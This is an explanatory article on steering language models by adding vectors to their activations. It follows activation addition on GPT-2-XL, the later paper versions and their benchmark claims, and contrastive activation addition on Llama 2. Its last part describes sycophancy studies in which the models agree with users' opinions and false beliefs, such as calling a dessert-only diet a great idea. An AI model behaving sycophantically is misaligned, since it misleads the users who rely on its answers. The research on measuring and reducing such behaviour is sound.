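Alex Turner, Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini posted their results on 13 May 2023, according to *Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. They had steered GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model that nostalgebraist used for the logit lens, by adding vectors to its activations. They called the method **activation addition** and the vectors **steering vectors**.

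To use it, researchers choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", a layer, and a coefficient c, which sets the strength. They run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before the chosen layer. Then they run the model on the prompt they want to steer, pause at the same layer, and change the stream at the first few positions:

new stream at position i = hᵢ + c × (pᵢ − nᵢ)

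Here h is the stream of the prompt being steered, p is the stream of the positive prompt ("Love"), and n is the stream of the negative prompt ("Hate"). The model then finishes its run as usual. Later positions are unchanged at that layer, but attention in higher layers can carry the change to them.

The post illustrates the addition with a "wedding" vector and the prompt "I love dogs", treating the stream at each position as one number instead of 1,600. GPT-2's software puts a marker before the text, so the prompt has four positions. The values for the wedding prompt are −10 at the marker and 36 at "wedding". The last row below subtracts an invented value of 6 for a second prompt, a blank space.

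| Stream before layer 6 | Marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Plus wedding vector, coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Plus wedding vector, coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |
| Plus wedding minus blank, coefficient 1 | −10 | 50 | 35 | 5 |

The marker comes first and later tokens can't affect it, so its value is the same for every prompt. Subtracting one prompt's values from another's therefore cancels it out, and the last row leaves it unchanged.

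The authors reported that steering worked better when they subtracted a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love". "Love" on its own, with a coefficient of 10, gave rather unloving text. When a commenter asked for evidence, the authors could offer only impressions from early testing. The commenter then ran a small blind comparison and found little difference. "Love" alone seemed more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, and each was more coherent 13 times.

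Ordinary prompting is a special case of activation addition. Giving the model a prompt is the same as starting from empty streams and adding the prompt's activations before the first layer with a coefficient of 1. Activation addition also allows later layers and negative or fractional coefficients.

### Love, dragons and a missing French vector

Much of the post consists of sample completions, some impressive and some not:

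| Steering vector | Layer | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" continues with "you're a wonderful person" |
| "Dragons live in Berkeley" − "People live in Berkeley" | 15 | 4 | someone who moved to Berkeley mentions "a large dragon collection" |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | visitors to the tower go to the Vatican, to Florence or to the French Quarter of New Orleans |
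| "Je m'appelle" − "My name is" | 6 | 5 | English text in which "appelle" is a mare |
| an instruction to follow "goose" with a special phrase − "I can say goose" | 10 | 7 | incoherent text |

The authors disclosed that they generally picked the best of three completions. For the example at the top of the post, they picked the best of 30 because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. Slight rewordings of the Eiffel Tower prompts were much less effective, for reasons they didn't understand. "Anger" minus "Calm" produced angry completions, but the same words in lower case had little effect, though the two vectors were similar in size.

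An hour's search for a French vector failed. A commenter then took three English sentences from Wikipedia and switched each into French partway through, at every possible point. Adding the activations of all these mixed sentences and subtracting those of the English originals made the smallest GPT-2 drift into something resembling French. Turner tried the recipe on GPT-2-XL. At layer 6 it scattered a few French words through the output, and at layer 20 the model switched to French fairly quickly. The recipe combined 56 additions, which worked at about 0.8 of their full strength but not at half, so Turner suspected that they were simply overwriting the stream. Neither model could write coherent French anyway. (Later methods average over many pairs of examples, which keeps the vector's size under control.)

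At a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was about as large as the residual stream it was added to. At 10, the coefficient used in the demonstration, the vector made up roughly ten elevenths of the stream at those positions. A random vector as large as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 made no obvious difference to the text. At ten times that size, it changed the content (Shrek was given female pronouns) but left the text about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. GPT-2-XL evidently tolerates a good deal of interference, so a change of subject or mood is better evidence of what a vector does than the fact that the text stays coherent.

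Even a coefficient of 2,000 left the anger example readable. Normalization explains part of this, because later layers respond to the direction of the stream and not its overall size. If the stream is (1, 0) and the vector is (0, 1), a coefficient of 10 turns the stream by 84 degrees, and raising it to 2,000 adds only about 6 more. A follow-up comment added that later layers' updates are tiny compared with such a large vector. The tuned lens showed the predictions at the altered positions settling at layer 20, where the vector was added. If later positions don't depend on the information the vector replaced, the completion can still make sense. None of this explains why a wedding vector with a coefficient of only 100 produced gibberish.

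The vector's effect also depended on where in the prompt it was added. With a "wedding" vector at layer 6, the team generated 100 completions for each of three positions and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". Completions averaged 0.70 such words with the vector at the front of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. But adding the vector at the end broke the grammar. After "I went up to my friend and said", the model's most likely next tokens included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". A commenter pointed out that these are natural continuations of the word "wedding", and the authors added the remark to the post.

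### Weddings, shipping and perplexity

Completions are easy to cherry-pick, so the team also measured how steering changed the model's predictions for existing text. They had GPT-4 write summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split them into sentences, and computed GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" minus blank vector. A useful vector should make the wedding sentences easier to predict without affecting predictions for the shipping sentences.

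At a coefficient of 1, the result depended on the layer:

- Before the first layer, the vector did not help with wedding sentences. At every other layer it lowered their perplexity.
- Before about layer 9, it also made shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict.
- From layer 10 to 17, it helped with wedding sentences at no cost to the shipping ones.
- In the last layers, it had little effect on either.

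The team varied the coefficient at two layers. At layer 6, larger values improved predictions on wedding text but sharply raised perplexity on other text. At layer 16, the benefit grew with little damage up to a coefficient of about 3, after which predictions got worse. Several demonstrations had used much larger coefficients, and the team acknowledged that some of these had probably harmed the model. Descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread showed the same pattern as the shipping text.

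They used the same sentences to check whether the vector just acts like an extra word. The figures below are perplexity divided by the unsteered model's perplexity, so a value under 1 is an improvement.

| Intervention | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" placed before each sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector and the extra word reduce loss by similar amounts, 0.13 and 0.12, but the extra word also raises loss on unrelated text by 0.12. This is reasonable evidence that the two interventions differ, but not that steering beats prompting, because nobody would choose that prompt. The authors acknowledged this and gave a full instruction to talk about weddings as the realistic alternative, but they did not test it here.

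The team also took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than normal. A vector recorded before layer 2 worked better, and scaling it up to the size of the usual steering vector helped further, but it was still less effective than the usual one. The layers before layer 20 must therefore contribute something to the steering vector beyond the identity of the words.

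For a second dataset, the team sampled 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet and steered with the word "worst". Predictions improved most for negative reviews and least for positive ones, as intended. But after layer 4 the vector made all three kinds easier to predict, so its effect was more general than adding negativity. The team therefore called it more disruptive than the wedding vector, even though it improved predictions.

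These tests are better evidence than the completions, but perplexity measures how well a steered model predicts sentences written by someone else, while a user would care about the sentences the model writes itself. The post gives word counts for some of the model's own sentences and mentions human ratings without presenting them. The team left standard benchmarks for the later paper.

### Directions the model responds to

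The post presents the results as evidence that GPT-2-XL represents concepts such as anger and weddings as linear directions. It quotes a summary by Aryan Bhatt, which splits the model into two parts. Let f(x) be the activation at layer 6 for an input x, and g the rest of the model. Then g(f(x) + f(Love) − f(Hate)) gives an output like g(f(x)) but more loving, and the same difference works for many inputs x. If the model stored "love" in a different form in each context, a vector from one prompt shouldn't work in another.

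They considered this stronger evidence than a linear probe, because a probe may find information the model ignores, while a steering vector has to change what the model does. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody is steering it. They noted in a footnote that there need not be a "wedding" direction in GPT-2-XL at all.

A vector made from a single pair of prompts also contains every difference between them, not just the intended one. The post's literature review gives an example from image generation. Researchers made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average of unsmiling faces from the average of smiling ones, but it also made faces less masculine, because the women in the photographs smiled more often. They had to balance the examples by gender to remove the side effect, and a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate" has no set of examples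 to balance.

The authors were puzzled by what happened when they added only some of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers, starting from the first. Wedding words became more common fairly smoothly as they included more. Turner had thought it 75% likely that a truncated vector would not work. A commenter with a background in high-dimensional geometry explained that half of a vector still points roughly the same way as the whole, whereas two unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles. The commenter used mental arithmetic to estimate the angle between the half and the whole at 60 degrees, but it is about 45, which strengthens the explanation. This explains the gradual rise but not why, on one prompt, the first 70% of the numbers worked better than all of them.

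The authors hoped that activation addition might one day switch a model's goals on and off, but thought it might change little more than style. Thomas Kwa called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but objected to the phrase "value editing" because nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner agreed and had already dropped the phrase. According to the comments, the method worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a larger chat model, and less well on GPT-J-6B, but the post includes no results for either.

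### The argument over task vectors

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues had already steered GPT-2 with vectors, starting from random ones and using gradient descent to adjust them until the model produced a chosen sentence. The post claimed only to be the first to steer language models this way without such optimization. The authors' review describes closely related parallel work from 2023 by Merullo and colleagues, who took the vector that one layer added to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" and used it elsewhere to turn "China" into "Beijing".

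Dan Hendrycks, who comments as Dan H, asked for a more thorough account of related work. He had looked for a mention of a December 2022 paper on task arithmetic and eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote. A **task vector** is a model's weights after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) minus its weights before. Adding the vector to a model's weights strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can therefore reduce toxic text by fine-tuning a model to be toxic and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model's weights.

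Hendrycks at first thought the related-work section ended after two papers, because of a stray break in the formatting. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, counted about ten and thought that was plenty. Hendrycks accepted the correction but still disagreed that the citations were sufficient, because most of the older work was less similar to the post than the paper he had in mind.

One reply said the two methods were quite different, because a task vector requires training on a lot of data, while a steering vector requires only a couple of short runs. Hendrycks asked whether the method that needs less computation also worked less well, and wrote that any serious machine learning venue would probably require the comparison. Another reply said a direct test, on toxicity for example, would be sensible, but nobody in the thread ran one.

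When someone pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, Hendrycks answered that priority usually depends on when a full-sized paper first appears on arXiv. Otherwise, he argued, researchers would rush out "snippets" before doing careful work. By that standard, even a detailed forum post does not establish priority.

A second critic praised the post as much more thorough than most on the site, but thought it had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use. The critic argued that it matters little whether researchers change weights or activations, or whether they find a direction by subtraction or training, because a simple average is much like one step of gradient descent. The critic also worried that readers would take the phrase "a new way of interacting with LLMs" literally, and that a moderator had quibbled with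 Hendrycks instead of addressing his point.

Turner replied that the task arithmetic paper was very different because its method changes weights and needs fine-tuning, and that steering might reach properties of a model that fine-tuning cannot. The first point is clearly correct. The second was a conjecture, and elsewhere in the comments Turner was unsure whether steering or task vectors would prove more important. The disagreement was partly about how similar two methods must be before researchers should compare them, which the efficiency argument can't resolve.

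Turner revised the post in response to the criticism. He moved related work from the footnotes to an appendix, added a paragraph on task arithmetic, and replaced the confusing break with subheadings. He cited Hendrycks's feedback as the reason for the main additions, and told the second critic that the comment would probably improve both the post and the forthcoming paper. The team was already preparing that paper with Gavin Leech, as they said when a reader reported that a DeepMind reading group was puzzled not to find the work on arXiv.

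### A similar complaint in 2024

The question came up again under a 2024 post reporting that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses a request. In a comment that Hendrycks had edited, Andy Zou objected that the post did not mention a very similar experiment in an October 2023 paper on representation engineering, of which Zou was the lead author and Hendrycks a co-author. Zou compared knowingly leaving out such closely related work to plagiarism or citation misconduct, but acknowledged that norms for blog posts are weaker.

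The post's authors replied that they had read the relevant section carefully beforehand and concluded that their findings were distinct, and they offered to discuss it on a call. Another commenter listed several ways in which the post went further, including less damage to the model's other abilities, and argued that people should be free to share research updates on the forum without a full literature review. That commenter also believed that their own earlier forum post was the first to alter refusal by this general approach, so who came first depended partly on whether forum posts count.

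Readers quickly voted the complaint down to −18. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the refusal post, publicly agreed that the paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, and the complainant accepted this as a resolution in a later edit. In another edit, the complainant called LessWrong "a place for ml research rough drafts" and said a missing citation there is not a big deal, but added that authors who expect others to cite a post should hold it to the standard of a paper. The refusal post had included a section on how to cite it.

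A forum commenter later complained that the maze and GPT-2 work on activation addition was under-cited in the field that had grown up around it. The commenter supplied two ready-made citations, both to the arXiv papers rather than the forum posts.

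## Activation addition as a paper, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, three months after the forum post on steering GPT-2-XL, the team posted a preprint on arXiv, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Gavin Leech joined the post's five authors on the paper. In later versions, the authors changed the title, used newer models and added comparisons with rival methods. They also claimed the best results so far on two tasks, but later withdrew the claim.

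| Text | Title | Models | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 preprint | *Activation Addition* | GPT-2 | controls broad properties of the output without damaging performance |
| November 2023 preprint | *Activation Addition* | adds Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B | the GPT-2 results carry over to larger models |
| October 2024 preprint | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | adds OPT and LLaMA-3 | state of the art on detoxification and on making negative text positive |
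| ICLR 2025 text | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | mainly LLaMA-3.1-8B | cheap and sometimes effective, but not state of the art |

"State of the art" means the best result so far on a given test. The ICLR 2025 text is on Leech's personal website.

### Writing up the post

According to Turner, David Udell's LessWrong post formed the basis of the paper, Leech was the technical writer and Monte MacDiarmid ran additional experiments. The October 2024 version credits Leech with a larger role, including designing new experiments, writing the procedure as a formal algorithm and reviewing the literature. According to Leech's site, that work took 190 hours.

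In the forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, the team describes the paper as a full write-up of the post with some systematic tests added. They call the method unusual because it needs no gradient descent and no training data beyond the two contrasting prompts. The summary on Leech's site makes a stronger but more tentative claim, calling it "the first? alignment method" to need neither.

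### Weddings on a larger scale

In the post, the team measured perplexity on a small set of sentences that GPT-4 wrote about weddings and shipping. For the paper, they used OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They counted a document as wedding-related if it contained any of a set of wedding words. They sampled 300,000 documents, half of them wedding-related, and split these into sentences. GPT-2-XL predicted wedding-related sentences better when they added the "weddings" minus blank vector at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1.

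In a second test, Turner and colleagues ran the steered and unsteered models on 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens in all, and averaged the change in log-probability for each token that appeared more than 20 times. Most of the averages formed a bell curve, but some tokens, mostly related to weddings, gained much more than expected from the curve. Fewer tokens had decreases that large. This is more specific evidence than a fall in perplexity, which could also come from a vector that makes all text a little easier to predict, as the "worst" vector had done with Yelp reviews.

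The authors also measured how often GPT-2-XL's own completions turned to weddings. More than 90% did when the vector was added at layer 6, the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector already worked at the first layer and became less effective after layer 6. In the post, adding the vector before the first layer had not helped the model predict wedding sentences, and layers 10 to 17 had worked best. The best layer evidently depends on whether the goal is to make the model write about a topic or to predict what other people write about it. The authors say that steering works best in the middle layers, but layer 6 is near the start of the model's 48 layers.

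Steering had less effect on other topics. In a test of several one-word vectors, each with a coefficient of 2, GPT-4o-mini judged whether 1,000 completions per vector were about the intended topic. Relevance rose by between 5% and 25%. The paper calls this a large boost, but comparison with the 90% for weddings suggests that its running example is unusually easy. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different coefficients. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, so this test cannot have been in the 2023 versions.

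### Checking for side effects

The team used 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, to test whether steering damages a model's knowledge. Each sentence has a gap and an expected word. The team measured P@K, the share of sentences for which the expected word is among the model's K most probable tokens.

Suppose the model ranks the expected words in three sentences 1st, 4th and 30th. P@1 is then 33%, P@5 is 67% and P@50 is 100%. If steering pushes the second word from 4th place to 7th, P@5 falls to 33% but P@10 stays at 67%. A single value of K can miss some damage, so the paper plots P@K for a range of values. The curves with and without the wedding vector were almost the same.

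After these tests, Turner wrote that the team was more confident that the method preserves a model's capabilities than it had been when the post came out. That confidence seems justified for the wedding vector. But the ConceptNet test provides little evidence about stronger vectors, and the later toxicity experiments used a different vector, a coefficient three times as large, and a much earlier layer.

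The team then repeated its GPT-2-XL experiments on Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B. It also checked its sampling settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The team had fixed these before starting, and the choice had come to look odd. One setting, **top-p**, was 0.3, which means that the program picks only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 30%. The team asked an outside researcher, who did not know its settings, to find the best ones for the unmodified GPT-2-XL. The researcher chose a top-p of 0.5 and a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. All the sample completions held up under the new settings, and the team thought them more impressive than before, though it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective.

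They also disclosed that they had left one of twelve vectors out of their examples because its first three completions were unusually poor. An appendix lists some vectors that failed.

### A new title and a stronger claim

By October 2024 the paper had a seventh author, Juan J. Vazquez, who ran the toxicity and sentiment experiments. It also included a new argument that models have abilities a plain question does not bring out, because asking a model to think step by step improves its answers without giving it any new information. The authors call this an elicitation overhang and suggest that steering might reach abilities that no prompt can.

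The authors give the example of a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. If it has learned its training data well, it gives eloquent mathematics a low probability because the data contains none, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Steering might activate both abilities at once. The experiments don't test this idea. They cover topics, toxicity, sentiment and recall of facts, and the authors say they have not examined the effect on reasoning.

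The main claim was that activation addition had achieved the state of the art on detoxification and on turning negative text positive. In the sentiment test, the model was meant to continue film reviews with text of the opposite sentiment. Success is the share of continuations that had the desired sentiment according to a classifier, a separate model trained to recognize sentiment. Disfluency is the perplexity that another language model assigns to the text, so lower is better.

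| Method, October 2024 | Success, positive to negative | Disfluency | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| OPT, PREADD | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
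| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

FUDGE and PREADD adjust the model's next-token probabilities as it writes. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict whether an unfinished text will end up with the desired property, and favours tokens that make this more likely. PREADD runs the model with and without an extra instruction and scales the difference between the two sets of logits. If an instruction to be rude raises the logit of an insult from 1 to 3, PREADD can apply the difference in reverse and lower it to −1. Activation addition works similarly, but takes the difference in a middle layer instead of at the output.

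The claim rested on the 0.669 in the last row, which comes from a newer model than PREADD's 0.624 does. PREADD did better in both directions on OPT, the only model for which the table includes both methods.

The comparison also mixed borrowed and new results. The figures for rival methods came from the 2023 paper that introduced PREADD, but the figure for the unsteered OPT model was a new measurement, and it showed a much higher rate of negative-to-positive success than that paper had reported. This difference probably explains why prompting appears to do worse than no steering (0.365 compared with 0.445), and it makes the other borrowed figures hard to compare with the new ones.

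The fluency scores were even less comparable. The borrowed figures came from a different scoring model and a top-p of 1.0, while the authors had kept their own top-p at 0.3. In the earlier three-token example, where "Paris" has a probability of 0.665, a model with a top-p of 0.3 always picks "Paris", and the perplexity is 1.5. With a top-p of 1.0, the same model sometimes picks the other tokens, and the perplexity is typically about 2.3. The authors reported that activation addition made text 1.5 to 3 times as disfluent and PREADD about 7 times, but some of that gap may have come from the different settings.

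### Toxicity in the ICLR text

For the ICLR version, Turner and colleagues tested the methods on a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, which they call LLaMA-3.1-8B in some places and LLaMA-3-8B in others. They raised top-p to 1.0 and added two stronger baselines, language model arithmetic (LMA), which combines the outputs of several models by a formula, and LMA with a classifier. They also added SelfDebias, which lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely when a prompt encourages toxic text.

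The authors measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it toxic. They used two datasets. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings from the web that can lead models into toxic completions, and the other dataset comes from /pol/, a notoriously offensive politics board on 4chan. They added a "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 3.

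| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
| LMA | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |
| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |

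On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition reduced toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best method, LMA with a classifier. It produced the least fluent text of the six methods and ranked third on toxicity, but PREADD, FUDGE and plain LMA were all within 0.003 of it, so the exact order of those four means little.

Activation addition came last on /pol/. It reduced toxicity by only 6%, compared with 37% for the best method, and raised disfluency from 19.3 to 48.0, equivalent to an increase in loss of 0.91. No other method raised disfluency by more than 3.5. Even the small drop in toxicity is doubtful, because text this disfluent may score as less toxic simply because it makes less sense.

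The user has to choose the layer and the coefficient, and the paper describes good settings as stable in practice. But with the same vector, layer and coefficient, disfluency rose by 28% on one of the two datasets and by 149% on the other.

The disfluency scores also partly measure how far the text has moved from what the unsteered model would have written, because LLaMA-3.1-8B did the scoring and was either the steered model itself or a closely related model. Such a departure is not always a fault in a method meant to change the text. But the rival methods were scored the same way, and most of them reduced toxicity further with little or no increase in disfluency.

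### Sentiment in the ICLR text

The authors repeated the sentiment test on 1,000 film reviews from the website IMDb, with the same layer and coefficient and a different classifier:

| Method | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency, positive to negative | Disfluency, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.207 | 0.200 | 17.23 | 18.49 |
| Prompted | 0.265 | 0.246 | 17.94 | 18.36 |
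| Activation addition | 0.395 | 0.349 | 29.18 | 29.30 |
| FUDGE | 0.367 | 0.302 | 17.93 | 19.75 |
| LMA | 0.423 | 0.378 | 16.74 | 16.69 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.471 | 0.459 | 17.01 | 17.51 |
| SelfDebias | 0.275 | 0.236 | 18.46 | 20.35 |
| PREADD | 0.420 | 0.339 | 19.30 | 19.05 |

Activation addition nearly doubled the success rate in one direction, raised it by three quarters in the other, and changed the sentiment much more often than prompting did. However, both versions of LMA beat it in both directions, and activation addition's text was again the least fluent by a wide margin.

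In the October table, PREADD's text was about seven times as disfluent as the unsteered model's, but here it was only 12% more disfluent in one direction and 3% in the other. Activation addition's apparent advantage in fluency had become a clear disadvantage. The sampling settings may not be the only reason, because the model and the scoring had also changed.

The October version also reported relevance, a measure of how similar a continuation was to the review it followed, which the ICLR table omits. On LLaMA-3, steering from negative to positive lowered relevance from 0.426 to 0.275, so the model was changing the subject as well as the sentiment.

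### Why the authors weakened the claim

Turner and colleagues give their reasons in the limitations section. They write that activation addition initially seemed to reach the state of the art on detoxification and one kind of sentiment steering, but that stronger methods had since come out. In their own standardized tests on /pol/, they also found that it does not reliably beat other methods across datasets, and they acknowledge that it substantially increases perplexity.

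The new competition explains only part of the change, because the October version had already included PREADD. In the ICLR tests, PREADD did better than activation addition on /pol/ and on turning positive reviews negative, did about as well on the other two tests, and was more fluent on all four. The standardized tests therefore seem to have mattered at least as much.

The tables still leave out two comparisons that readers might want. On the forum, Dan Hendrycks had asked how steering compares with task vectors, which change a model's weights. The paper includes task vectors in a chart of related methods, but not in either set of results. The results also don't include any other method that steers activations. The closest such method is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023. ITI uses trained linear probes to decide where to steer,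 adds its vector at every position in the text and needs dozens of examples, whereas activation addition needs two prompts. Without a comparison, the tables can't show whether ITI's extra examples give better control.

### One thanked reviewer and an ICLR submission

In the October 2024 version, the authors thank an anonymous reviewer from ICML, another large machine learning conference, for "extremely thoughtful comments". ICML had presumably not accepted the paper, since they went on to submit it to ICLR. They don't say which changes the reviewer prompted. The new title, the benchmarks and the argument about elicitation could equally have come from that review, from Vazquez's arrival or from the authors' own plans.

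The acknowledgements also list 18 people who commented on an earlier draft, including Oliver Habryka, Thomas Kwa and Neel Nanda. Hendrycks is not listed, although his criticism had led Turner to expand the post's account of related work.

ICLR's reviewers are unlikely to have influenced the October version, because ICLR normally sends out reviews in November. The weaker claim came later, which would fit a revision during ICLR's discussion period. Reviewers also often request changes like these, such as comparisons with newer rival methods, a second toxicity dataset and the same settings for every method. But the authors attribute the changes to the rival methods and their own tests, and don't mention reviewers, so we can only infer that ICLR's reviewers prompted them. Leech's site links to the submission on OpenReview but gives no decision, and it still lists the work as a preprint.

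### Claims that lasted and claims that went

The basic method is the same in every version. The wedding vector and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector are still the main examples, and the ConceptNet result has not changed. The authors still see the method's success as evidence that models represent concepts as linear directions. They say they were surprised that activations from separate runs could be combined at all, since nobody had trained the model to allow it.

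The paper also kept the claim that the method needs few resources, but stated it more modestly. The method needs no backward passes (the step in training that works out how to adjust each weight), and a steering vector takes up no space in the prompt. In October the paper called the saved prompt space a small advantage, because some models could by then accept millions of tokens. The method requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

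The claims about side effects became weaker. In the October abstract, steering worked "while preserving performance on off-target tasks", which became "sometimes preserving" in the ICLR abstract. The conclusion changed from "lightweight and effective" to "lightweight and sometimes effective", with good results on topics and mixed results on toxicity and sentiment. However, the ICLR discussion still suggests that steering can redirect a model "without damaging general performance".

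The ICLR text on Leech's site lacks two bolder statements from October. One was speculation that activation addition changes a model's current mix of goals and priorities, the last trace of the "value editing" that Turner had hoped for after the maze experiments. The other cited the method's better results as evidence that it can bring out abilities that prompting cannot.

The state-of-the-art claim by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues is still online in the October 2024 version of their paper on arXiv and in that version's abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

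## Contrastive activation addition and later tests of steering vectors

In the summer of 2023, Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, began making steering vectors by averaging over thousands of prompt pairs instead of using just one, to reduce the effect of accidental differences between prompts. The work grew into **contrastive activation addition** (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Alex Turner, described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The paper appeared in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Outside researchers have since tested CAA and similar methods much more thoroughly than activation addition.

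### From one pair to 5,000

Panickssery began with **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic had published a dataset of questions in which a person introduces themselves, gives an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. For the first post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Panickssery sampled 5,000 of these questions and ran each one through Llama-2-7B, a Meta model without chat training, once with the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two runs' activations at the last token, after layer 29 of 32.

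The questions were matters of opinion, but adding the vector also made the model's answers less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and subtracting it made them more truthful. With the vector added, the model said that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you; with the vector subtracted, it said you would be fine. Panickssery concluded that agreeing with people's opinions and repeating their false beliefs partly share a cause.

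A second post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, followed on 9 August. It used the chat version of the same model, which Meta had trained on human ratings. The model called eating only dessert a great idea when the vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted. Panickssery also reported that subtracting the vector made the model more disagreeable in general, which occasionally led to factual errors, and that very strong steering harmed its grammar.

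### The A/B format

CAA uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, labelled A and B. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The vector for a layer is

v = average over questions of (stream at the matching letter − stream at the opposite letter)

To steer, researchers add a multiple of v at the same layer:

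new stream = old stream + c × v

Contrastive activation addition applies the steering vector at every position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates. The earlier activation addition method changed only the first few positions of the prompt.

The two copies of a question differ by a single token, so most of what they have in common cancels out. The letter itself doesn't cancel within a pair, but it can cancel across pairs. Suppose the first number in a two-number stream records the letter and the second records the behaviour:

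| Question | At the matching letter | At the opposite letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answer is A | (3, 1.2) | (−3, 0.2) | (6, 1) |
| Matching answer is B | (−3, 0.9) | (3, 0.1) | (−6, 0.8) |
| Average | | | (0, 0.9) |

With equal numbers of each kind, the average contains only the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the real activations and found that they always separated by letter. About a third of the way through the model, they also began to separate by behaviour, sometimes abruptly. For refusal, this separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

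### The argument over finetuning

In the comments on the August post, Turner wrote that the vector seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's finetuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked how anyone could know that. He argued that Meta had probably not trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would have removed it. He also thought the effect might resemble a single large step of ordinary training. Turner replied that he meant only that steering improved on whatever Meta had done, but he expected the benefits of steering and finetuning to add up.

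Another commenter noticed that most of the results lacked an unsteered model for comparison. Panickssery ran that comparison and confirmed that subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it.

The team tested the disagreement over finetuning and reported the result when it announced CAA on the forum. It used the same question pairs to compute a sycophancy vector and to finetune the model, and finetuned only the layer where it added the vector. The finetuned models chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new questions. The team then removed the answer options and asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to rate the models' free-text answers. Adding the vector to a model finetuned to be sycophantic made it more sycophantic. But finetuning and steering each reduced sycophancy to about zero, so the team couldn't tell whether combining them would reduce it further.

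One commenter concluded that Greenblatt had been right, because finetuning had basically removed the sycophancy. Turner replied that he had predicted the benefits of steering and finetuning would add up, not that steering would beat finetuning, and he offered to run a harder test. He also edited the announcement to stop singling out Greenblatt. The experiment supports Greenblatt's original point, but it does not test Turner's prediction for reducing sycophancy, which was the practical aim.

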